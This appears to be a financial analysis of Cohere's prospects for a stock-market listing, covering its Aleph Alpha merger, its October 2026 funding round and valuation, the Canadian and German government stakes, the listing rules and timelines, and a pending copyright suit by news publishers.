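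Cohere's shareholders would own about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent, according to Komo, a business directory. This is the best available estimate of the split, but it is less reliable than a figure from either company. The *Financial Times* reported in April that the combined company would be worth around $20 billion. If both reports are right, Aleph Alpha's owners will receive shares worth about $2 billion, roughly 16 times what the company had raised from venture investors.

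Cohere seems to be paying mostly in its own shares, so it can make even a large acquisition without a listing, at least when the seller accepts its private valuation. But the deal also gives Cohere new shareholders who will eventually want to sell.

The merger had not closed by late November, as far as the public record shows:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 24 April | The companies announce a plan, subject to approval by shareholders and regulators |
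| 16 September | They sign a definitive agreement and expect to close later in the year |
| 29 October | BetaKit describes Cohere as being in the final steps of the purchase |
| 26 November | A German news report still describes the merger as agreed, not completed |

As of 6 December, neither company appears to have announced that the deal had closed. In its September announcement, Cohere said the deal still needed final regulatory approvals. The deal would bring the workforce to more than 1,000, and Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, would become Cohere's chief operating officer once it closed.

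The merger could eventually help Cohere list, because it gives the company German government customers, more researchers and a stronger claim to be an international supplier of sovereign AI. But in the short run it is a reason to wait. A prospectus written before the merger closed would have to describe a company whose size, management and ownership were about to change, and Cohere might also need to provide accounts for Aleph Alpha. Investors would want at least a few quarters of combined results to judge whether the merger had worked.

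### Schwarz Group's commitment

Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns the Lidl supermarkets, was already a shareholder in Aleph Alpha. When the companies announced the merger, Schwarz committed €500 million (about $600 million) to Cohere's next funding round. Later reports used different exchange rates, so Deutscher gives $573 million. In October, the Pforzheimer-Zeitung headline *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) put Schwarz's investment in the "billions". The article's summary links the billions to the capital Cohere was raising, so the headline writer probably confused Schwarz's share with the whole round.

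*Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the announcement from the group's technology division, Schwarz Digits, calls the money "structured financing". The phrase usually means an investor gets something more complicated than ordinary shares, such as a loan that converts into shares or a guaranteed minimum return. The announcement doesn't give the terms, which could matter a good deal in an IPO because an investor with a guaranteed return may be entitled to extra shares if the listing price is low.

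Schwarz can also earn money from Cohere's growth without selling shares, because the combined company plans to offer its products on STACKIT, Schwarz's cloud service. That probably makes it a more patient shareholder than a venture capital fund with a deadline for repaying its own investors.

### Aisle and the smaller deals

Cohere's other known acquisition target is Aisle, a Czech cybersecurity startup. BetaKit reported on 29 October that Cohere had bought it that month, but Cohere's website describes a letter of intent and a plan "to acquire" the company. A letter of intent usually comes before the final contract, and either side can normally still withdraw, so it is safer to treat the purchase as proposed.

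Rieger counts four European deals in 2026, which implies two besides Aleph Alpha and Aisle. Buying several companies in a year can fill gaps in a product range before it is presented to stock market investors. Cohere could show them a workplace platform, a security product and a European research centre as well as its models. But its managers must now combine these businesses while closing a funding round, which would have left them little time for an IPO in 2026.

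### The October funding round

On 29 October 2026 Cohere announced the first close of its Series E, its fifth main funding round. A first close means the company has signed up one group of investors and can add others later on similar terms. Cohere is aiming to raise up to C$7 billion, or about $5 billion. According to Komo, it had raised roughly $1.5 billion before Schwarz's commitment, so the full round would bring in more than three times as much as all its earlier rounds combined.

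Chadwick said the first close included "most of it." If that means more than half, investors had committed at least $2.5 billion. Canada's maximum of $1.14 billion and Schwarz's $600 million add up to $1.74 billion, which would leave at least $760 million from everyone else. Cohere may not have received all of that money, since the Canadian government will pay in stages.

Investor demand seems to have been strong. Seven weeks before the $5 billion target, the *Globe and Mail* had reported one of $2 billion to $3 billion, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026). Cohere's French rival Mistral had just raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, so private investors were willing to pay for AI companies outside the United States and China. A company that can increase its private fundraising target by two thirds has little reason to accept the cost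 and scrutiny of an IPO for the same money.

Dina names seven participants:

| Investor | New or returning | Other interest in Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz Group, lead investor | Aleph Alpha shareholder | Sells cloud services that will carry Cohere's products |
| Government of Canada | New as a direct investor | Wants a domestic AI supplier |
| Bell Ventures | New | Its parent company is a customer |
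| Bullhound Capital | New | None known |
| Inovia Capital | Returning | None known |
| Nvidia | Returning | Sells the chips that run AI models |
| Prosperity7 Ventures | Returning | Belongs to the oil company Aramco, which sponsors a customer, the Aston Martin racing team |

Large fund managers that mainly own listed shares, such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, often join a company's last private round before an IPO. They get to know the business and can buy more when it lists. None of them is among the investors Cohere has named, though the list may be incomplete. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) cites a count of more than 60 investors. Even so, most of the named backers have a reason to support Cohere besides a quick profit on its shares, so the round looks less like a final step before a listing than Patience's forecast of one last private round would suggest.

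### Reconciling the valuations

News reports in October gave Cohere's valuation as $20.5 billion, C$35.7 billion or C$36 billion. The figures are consistent. Chadwick specified that $20.5 billion excluded the new money, according to 杨 (2026), in *Cohere正在推进一轮大规模融资，估值超200亿美元*, which makes it a pre-money valuation. Cohere's own figure is post-money and assumes that it raises the full amount. At the exchange rate of about C$1.40 to the dollar implied by the size of the round:

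$20.5 billion + $5 billion = $25.5 billion

$25.5 billion × 1.40 = C$35.7 billion

Trinh's C$36 billion is the same number rounded. If Cohere raised only $3 billion, the post-money valuation would be $23.5 billion, or about C$32.9 billion, slightly below the C$33.7 billion that BetaKit gives for Mistral. If Gomez meant valuation when he said Cohere is now the largest AI company outside the United States and China, his claim therefore depends on how much of the round Cohere completes.

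This arithmetic works only if the entire C$7 billion buys new shares from the company, because money paid to employees or early investors for existing shares would not add to Cohere's value. The Series E therefore seems to have given existing shareholders no chance to sell.

Cohere's previous valuation was about $7 billion, in September 2025. It had raised $500 million at a $6.8 billion valuation in August, and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) reported another $100 million the following month. Reports that the company's value had roughly tripled compare that $7 billion, which includes the money raised in that round, with a new figure that excludes the money raised in the latest one. This is the right comparison for existing shareholders, because new money increases the company's total value without increasing the price of each share.

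### What investors are paying for each dollar of revenue

The revenue multiple depends on which valuation and which date's ARR go into it:

| Valuation | ARR | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $7bn, September 2025 | $150m, October 2025 | 47 |
| $7bn, September 2025 | $240m, end of 2025 | 29 |
| $20.5bn, October 2026, before new money | About $400m, September 2026 | 51 |
| $25.5bn, October 2026, with the full round | About $400m, September 2026 | 64 |

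Most of the rise in Cohere's valuation in the year to October 2026 came from higher sales, and only a small part from investors paying more per dollar of sales. The multiple was about 51 by October 2026, compared with 47 a year earlier using the ARR that Cohere disclosed in October 2025. Dividing the $7 billion valuation by the $240 million in the investor memo reported in February gives a starting multiple of only 29. That exaggerates the increase because it combines a September 2025 price with sales three months later, after Cohere's best quarter.

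The multiple of 51 may also be slightly too high. The $20.5 billion valuation may include Aleph Alpha, since it is so close to the $20 billion reported for the combined company in April, but Cohere's ARR probably doesn't include Aleph Alpha's sales. Subtracting a 10 percent share for Aleph Alpha would leave about $18.5 billion, or 46 times ARR.

If the April and October valuations cover the same business, Cohere's valuation hardly changed in six months. Its ARR was probably a little under $300 million in late April, so a $20 billion valuation was nearly 70 times ARR. Investors in October paid about the same price for a company with a third more sales. Cohere's sales could keep catching up with its valuation this way, but only if the company avoids raising the price again in each new round.

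### The Canadian government's stake

The Canadian government has committed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere equity, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). If it pays the full amount at the same price as the other investors, it will own about 4.5 percent of the company. The government calls the investment commercial and will make it in stages, with regular reports on whether Cohere is keeping its promises.

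| Cohere's commitment | Likely effect on a listing |
|---|---|
| Create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030 | Higher costs, later profit |
| Commit at least C$1.7bn to more computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030 | Greater need for capital |
| Keep its Canadian incorporation and Canadian headquarters | Limits where and how it can restructure |
| Invest in Canadian research partnerships and create openings for students and graduates | Little |
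| Keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Little |

None of these commitments requires a listing, forbids one or sets a date for one. The release is only a summary, and the investment agreement could give the government rights that apply in an IPO, as private investors' agreements usually do. But the government would probably have mentioned a promise to list in Toronto, because it would have been popular with Canadian voters.

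Cohere would break its commitment to stay incorporated in Canada if it created an American parent company before listing in New York, as some foreign startups do. It can still sell shares there as a Canadian company. The merger plan, which gives Cohere headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, is also compatible with the commitment, since the government asked for a Canadian headquarters but did not ask that it be the only one.

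The public money will cover less of Cohere's losses than its size suggests. The government may put in C$1.6 billion, but Cohere must commit at least C$1.7 billion to Canadian infrastructure. The 1,000 new technical jobs, at an average of $200,000 a year each, would add a further $200 million to annual spending, equal to about 70 percent of Cohere's estimated revenue over the latest twelve months.

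Federal institutions had already invested in Cohere. *Cohere raises another US$100M as BDC joins backers* (Hemmadi, 2025) lists the Business Development Bank of Canada, Export Development Canada and the Public Sector Pension Investment Board among its backers. The government's direct stake is more politically exposed because the prime minister announced it himself. If Cohere listed and its shares fell, opposition politicians could calculate the taxpayers' loss each day. The government might therefore prefer Cohere to wait until it could list well above the October price.

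On the other hand, a listing would let the government prove that it had made a profit and sell its shares when it chose. Canada took shares in General Motors during the carmaker's 2009 rescue, sold some in GM's IPO the next year and sold the last of them in 2015. It bought those shares in an emergency, and it has given no sign that it wants to sell its Cohere stake so quickly.

### Germany's one-euro stake

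The German government is also buying a stake in Cohere for one euro. Knauth (2026), in *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere*, reported on 26 November that the finance ministry had approved the purchase. The stake gives Germany extensive special rights. A spokesperson for the digital ministry said Cohere would commit to protecting jobs, research and investment in Germany. The government is also considering a larger stake.

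Cohere had promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" in its September merger release (2026), and the one-euro share looks like the legal means of providing them. It resembles a golden share, which gives a government power over certain decisions however little of the company it owns. Golden shares don't prevent a listing. The British government holds one in both BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, which trade in London.

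But investors will want to know exactly what Germany can block. A veto over a sale of the company, for example, would make it less likely that a buyer will one day offer shareholders a high price. At the end of November, Cohere was still settling a new shareholder's rights, and it may soon have to negotiate a larger German investment. A company close to publishing a prospectus would normally have finished such negotiations.

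### How a high private price can delay a listing

Investors in private rounds usually buy preferred shares. If another company buys the business, these investors get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. In an IPO, preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones and lose this protection. Investors who paid a high price therefore have good reason to oppose a listing at a lower one, and large investors often negotiate the right to block it or to receive compensation.

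The compensation can be expensive. Square, a payments company, listed in 2015 at $9 a share after its last private investors had paid $15.46, so it had to issue them extra shares. If an investor with full protection paid $15 a share and the company listed at $10, the investor would need 50% more shares to avoid a loss, and issuing them would shrink everyone else's stake. It is not publicly known whether Cohere's investors have this protection, though Schwarz's structured financing is an obvious deal to check.

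Cohere's business would be worth about $12 billion at the multiple of about 30 at which Anthropic traded on 4 December. Even if investors counted the full $5 billion of new cash, the company would be worth $17 billion, a third less than its post-money valuation. The Canadian government would have lost about C$530 million on paper, assuming it had paid in full.

If its ARR kept growing by 18 percent a quarter, Cohere would be worth the full $25.5 billion at that multiple in mid-November 2027. But its new backers want a profit, not just their money back. If they expect 25 percent a year, the number of quarters until Cohere is worth enough is

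ln(25.5 ÷ 12) ÷ [ln(1.18) − ln(1.25) ÷ 4],

or about 6.9, which points to June 2028. Any cash left from the round would bring these dates forward, and slower growth would push them back. Cohere's backers could also accept a lower price, especially if they came to think that the shares would fall further. But the October round gives them a reason to prefer 2028 to early 2027.

### Why Cohere may still have to list

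The new money should last for some time. If Cohere raises the full $5 billion and spends $1.2 billion of it on Canadian infrastructure, the remaining $3.8 billion could cover losses of nearly $1.3 billion a year from 2027 to 2029. That annual loss would be more than four times Cohere's estimated revenue over the latest twelve months. If it raised only $2.5 billion and spent the same amount on infrastructure, it could still lose about $430 million a year through 2029. Gomez forecasts that Cohere will be profitable by then.

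These sums depend on Cohere remaining fairly cheap to run, which it may not. The government expects its investment to help Cohere develop "far more advanced models", and the cost of training such models has risen quickly across the industry. Cohere could spend $5 billion in two years if it tried to match the largest American developers. It would then need an even bigger funding round, and few private investors can contribute to a round that size without putting too much of their money into a single company. Stock markets can supply larger sums, as they did in Anthropic's IPO.

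Cohere's investors will also need to sell their shares eventually, and the events of 2026 have removed most of the alternatives to a listing. Few companies could afford to buy Cohere for more than $25 billion. Most of those that could are American, and selling to one of them would undermine the independence that Cohere sells to its customers. Canada's conditions and Germany's special rights would make such a sale harder still. Shareholders can sell to one another privately, but the venture funds that invested in 2021 probably couldn't sell their entire stakes that way. The government money therefore makes an early IPO less likely, because Cohere can wait, but it also makes an eventual IPO more likely, because the company is now much harder to sell.

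## Listing rules, the calendar and what a prospectus would disclose

Cohere can't sell shares to the public until it publishes a prospectus, and it doesn't appear to have published one as of 6 December 2026. Under American rules, it would then have to wait 15 days before presenting the shares to investors. To list in 2026, it would have to publish a prospectus almost immediately and hold its IPO between Christmas and New Year.

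### The filing record

Companies publish American prospectuses on EDGAR, the online database of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Canadian ones on SEDAR+. Reporters watch both, so a Cohere prospectus would make the news within hours. No outlet appears to have reported one. According to Forge's *Cohere IPO*, a profile on a marketplace for private shares, Cohere had not filed for an IPO as of 31 October. Rieger mentioned no filing either when she wrote on 23 November about whether Cohere would follow Anthropic.

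A confidential submission is harder to rule out. According to the law blog Cooley PubCo (2025), a company that drops its plan to list may never have to publish the draft. Cohere could have a draft under review now, or could have submitted one in the spring and abandoned it, without the public knowing.

News of confidential submissions often gets out. In March 2026, unnamed sources revealed that the AI chipmaker Cerebras had filed confidentially, and the company published its prospectus on 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026). Anthropic announced its own submission. Dozens of bankers, lawyers and auditors work on a large IPO, so the lack of any leak about Cohere is modest evidence that it has not submitted a draft. If Cohere publishes a prospectus after a confidential review, it will also have to publish its earlier drafts,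 which will show when the review began.

### The American process

Cohere would start with audited accounts. A company with less than $1.235 billion of yearly revenue generally qualifies as an "emerging growth company" under American law, and needs two years of them instead of three. Apart from the 15 days, the times below are rules of thumb:

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Auditing the accounts and drafting the prospectus | Two to six months |
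| First comments from the SEC | About four weeks |
| Revised drafts and further comments | One to three months |
| Public prospectus to first investor presentation | At least 15 days |
| Investor presentations, known as the road show | One to two weeks |
| Pricing to first trade | Overnight |

A large or unusual company can take longer. Anthropic published its prospectus 147 days after announcing its confidential submission, and its shares began trading 24 days after that. Cohere could ask for a quicker review, since the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) says the agency will consider reasonable requests.

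The 15-day rule still appears to be in force. The SEC widened access to confidential review in March 2025 but left the process for IPOs substantially unchanged, according to JD Supra's *SEC expands confidential review of registration statements*. In September 2026 it opened the process to issuers of asset-backed securities (bonds backed by pools of loans) and imposed the same 15-day wait, according to Dunshee (2026) in *Draft Registration Statements*. That announcement doesn't cover ordinary IPOs, but the SEC is unlikely to have imposed the wait on new types of issuer after dropping it for everyone else. Congress also wrote the 15 days into the law for emerging growth companies, so SEC staff could not remove the wait for Cohere just by changing their own procedures.

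In May 2026, the SEC proposed wider changes that would make it easier for companies to raise more money after listing and extend lighter disclosure rules to more of them, according to Manatt's *SEC Proposes Significant Changes to Advance “Make IPOs Great Again” Agenda*. They were still proposals at the end of October. Cohere can already use many of the lighter rules because its revenue is low enough, so it has little reason to wait for the new ones.

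### Why December is too late

The last trading day of 2026 is Thursday 31 December, so Cohere would have to price its shares by the evening of the 30th. If it published a prospectus on Monday 7 December, it could begin its road show on Tuesday the 22nd. That would leave six trading days to sell the shares, including a shortened session on Christmas Eve, or two days if it published a week later.

Six days can be enough. Anthropic began trading nine days after the earliest date it could have started its road show, and at the same pace Cohere would begin trading on New Year's Eve. But many fund managers would be on holiday, and a bank setting the price that week would risk getting it badly wrong because it had too few orders. American rules let a company sound out large investors privately before it publishes anything, but that would help only if Cohere had already done so.

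The SEC would also need to have nearly finished reviewing a draft that nobody outside the process knows about. Cohere could skip the road show by choosing a direct listing, but the same 15-day wait would then apply before its registration takes effect. A direct listing would save a few days at most and usually raises no money.

### Dates for a company that starts now

The table below assumes that Cohere begins preparing on 7 December. The row with the earliest dates allows eight weeks for preparation and ten weeks for the review. The other two rows use Anthropic's 147 days for the review, and the last one also allows six months for preparation. All three rows use Anthropic's 24 days from publication to trading.

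| | Draft submitted | Prospectus published | Trading begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick preparation and review | 1 February 2027 | 12 April | 6 May |
| Quick preparation, slower review | 1 February 2027 | 28 June | 22 July |
| Slow preparation and review | 7 June 2027 | 1 November | Late November |

The procedures therefore allow a listing between May and November 2027. Summer is probably a better guess than May, because Cohere still has to complete a merger and settle a new government shareholder's rights. If it had confidentially submitted a draft on 1 December, a ten-week review would allow trading to begin in early March.

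Cohere would also need audited accounts for 2026 by the end of March at the latest, assuming its financial year ends in December. Waiting for them would suit Cohere fairly well, since its revenue should be much higher in 2026 than in 2025.

### Accounts for Aleph Alpha

The merger could add months of accounting work. American rules require separate audited accounts for an acquired business that is large relative to its buyer. One of the tests compares the purchase price with the buyer's stock market value or, if the buyer isn't listed, with its total assets. A result above 20 percent generally requires one year of accounts, and one above 40 percent requires two. Above 50 percent, the buyer needs the accounts even if the deal is only probable. Otherwise it has about 75 days after closing to provide them.

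If the reported terms are right, Cohere is paying about $2 billion for Aleph Alpha. Cohere had raised only about $1.5 billion before this year's round and had spent some of it, so its total assets at the end of 2025 were very likely below $2 billion. The test normally uses the last annual accounts before the deal, so the result would be over 100 percent.

That seems a poor measure of Aleph Alpha's importance, since $2 billion is only about 10 percent of Cohere's private valuation. Cohere could ask the SEC to waive the requirement on those grounds, and JD Supra's account of the 2025 changes suggested that the staff might be more open to such requests than before. If the SEC refused, Aleph Alpha would need two years of accounts under American or international standards. It probably keeps its books under German rules, so converting and auditing them could delay the prospectus.

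The other acquisitions are probably too small to need separate accounts individually, but the SEC also considers smaller deals together.

### New York, Toronto or both

Cohere could list by any of the main routes and still keep its promise to stay incorporated in Canada. In the United States, it would probably count as a foreign private issuer. A foreign company loses that status only if Americans hold more than half of its votes and it has another strong link to the country, such as most of its assets or directors being there. The publishers suing Cohere describe both Toronto and San Francisco as its principal places of business, but that matters only if Americans hold most of the votes, and Cohere's promise to remain Canadian-owned suggests they don't.

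| | Foreign private issuer | Domestic issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Form used for an IPO | F-1 | S-1 |
| Accounting standards | International standards allowed | American standards required |
| Quarterly reports to the SEC | Not required | Required |
| Confidential review | Available | Available |

Foreign private issuer status would save Cohere some work, because it would let the company report under the international accounting standards that Canadian companies commonly use. The SEC asked for views in June 2025 on narrowing the definition of a foreign private issuer, so Cohere couldn't assume that the current test would last.

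For a Toronto listing, Cohere would file its prospectus with the Ontario Securities Commission, and the other provinces would largely rely on that review. Canadian regulators have accepted confidential drafts since 2020, so a Toronto IPO could also be under way without the public knowing. Choosing Toronto would save little time this year, because the regulators normally aim to send first comments on a new prospectus within ten working days, which would be 21 December for one filed on 7 December.

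Listing in New York and Toronto at the same time, as Shopify did in 2015, is probably the best fit. New York would give Cohere access to more capital, which Gomez has called the main constraint, while Toronto would please the Canadian government and make the shares easier for Canadian funds to hold. The main drawback is the extra work, since two regulators would review the offering and Canadian rules would require quarterly reports.

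Cohere could instead list first in Toronto. After twelve months of reporting there, large Canadian companies can usually register in the United States with mostly Canadian documents. Cohere could submit Form 40-F, which is used to list existing shares, for confidential review, according to BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements*. But a company that listed in Toronto in mid-2027 could not list in New York this way until mid-2028.

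### What a prospectus would add to the memo

A prospectus would answer most of the questions that the February memo left open, at least in the parts CNBC published:

| Subject | Memo, as CNBC reported it | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $240m of ARR | At least two years of audited revenue |
| Profit or loss | Gross margin of about 70% | Net loss, including research and staff shares |
| Cash | Nothing | Cash balance, debts and yearly cash use |
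| Large customers | Nothing | Each one that provides 10% or more of revenue |
| Contract length | Nothing | Value of signed work still to be delivered, and when |
| Governments | Growing interest from regulated industries | Probably a share of revenue or a risk warning |

The customer figures could change investors' view of Cohere more than anything else in a prospectus. When Cerebras first tried to list in 2024, its prospectus showed that the Abu Dhabi company G42 had supplied 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of that year. On Cohere's estimated trailing revenue of $285 million, a customer would have to pay about $28.5 million a year to reach the 10 percent disclosure threshold. Cohere would not have to name that customer in its accounts. A company with eleven customers at 9 percent each would have nothing to disclose under this rule.

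Forge lists two of Cohere's large customers, Oracle and Fujitsu, among the company's investors. A shareholder may buy a product partly to support its investment, so potential investors will want to know how much revenue comes from these customers. The prospectus would have to describe important dealings with major shareholders, but dealings with smaller shareholders might fall outside the rules.

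If Cohere used ARR to promote its shares, the SEC would expect it to define the measure and explain the calculation. Readers could then tell whether the $240 million included contracts that customers had not started paying for. Cohere would probably also have to publish its most important agreements, possibly including those that set out Schwarz's financing terms and Germany's special rights.

A prospectus could still omit the renewal rate, which many software companies give but no rule specifically requires. A company can also exclude contracts of a year or less from its total for undelivered work. That total may be small for a supplier paid by usage, even if its customers are loyal.

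Audited figures sometimes improve a company's reputation. In April, Cerebras published a 2025 profit of $87.9 million on revenue of $510 million, after a loss of $484.8 million in 2024. Cohere is unlikely to report a profit, but its loss could be smaller than sceptics expect.

### The publishers' copyright suit

A prospectus would have to describe the copyright suit that 14 publishers, including Condé Nast and the *Guardian*, filed against Cohere in a New York federal court on 13 February 2025. In Advance Local Media's *Complaint* (2025), the publishers accuse Cohere of copying articles to train its Command models and of copying more from the web while answering users' questions. They say Command reproduces articles in full, quotes long passages or gives summaries that replace the original. They also bring a trademark claim, alleging that Command invented articles and attributed them to the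 publishers. They want damages and a court order to stop the copying.

Cohere asked the court to dismiss part of the case. It argued that many of Command's summaries only restate facts, which copyright doesn't protect, in new sentences. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected that argument on 13 November 2025, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) recounts. She also let the trademark claims proceed, along with claims that Cohere is responsible for infringement by others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast Copyright Lawsuit Over Cohere’s AI Training Advances* (2025).

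Her ruling doesn't mean that Cohere broke the law, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Cohere had not asked the court to dismiss the claim over training, which is still undecided.

The two sides have since been gathering evidence. In the latest reported order, from June 2026, a magistrate judge sided with Cohere and told the publishers to hand over their newsroom policies on using AI, according to Weld's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* (2026). Under the schedule set in the spring, both sides have until 18 December 2026 to request a ruling without a trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026). Judge McMahon has already revised the schedule once and could do so again. A decision would normally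 take months, so it could arrive while Cohere was preparing a 2027 listing.

American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work registered in time, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The publishers listed more than 4,000 articles as examples. Damages for 4,000 articles would total between $3 million and $120 million, or up to $600 million if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic paid about $3,000 per book to settle a piracy case in 2025, and at that rate Cohere would owe about $12 million. The total could be higher if the publishers proved that Cohere had copied more articles.

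Cohere could afford most of these sums after its October round, though $600 million would be more than twice its estimated yearly revenue. An order restricting models trained on the articles could be worse, because Cohere might have to retrain the models and replace the copies running in customers' data centres. Losing access to news sites would do less damage, since Cohere's business customers mainly ask about their own documents.

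The suit doesn't prevent a listing. Companies often go public with serious cases pending, and investors can offer a lower price to account for the risk. Cohere would still have a reason to settle first if the publishers would accept a modest sum, because it could then replace an open-ended warning in its prospectus with a known cost.
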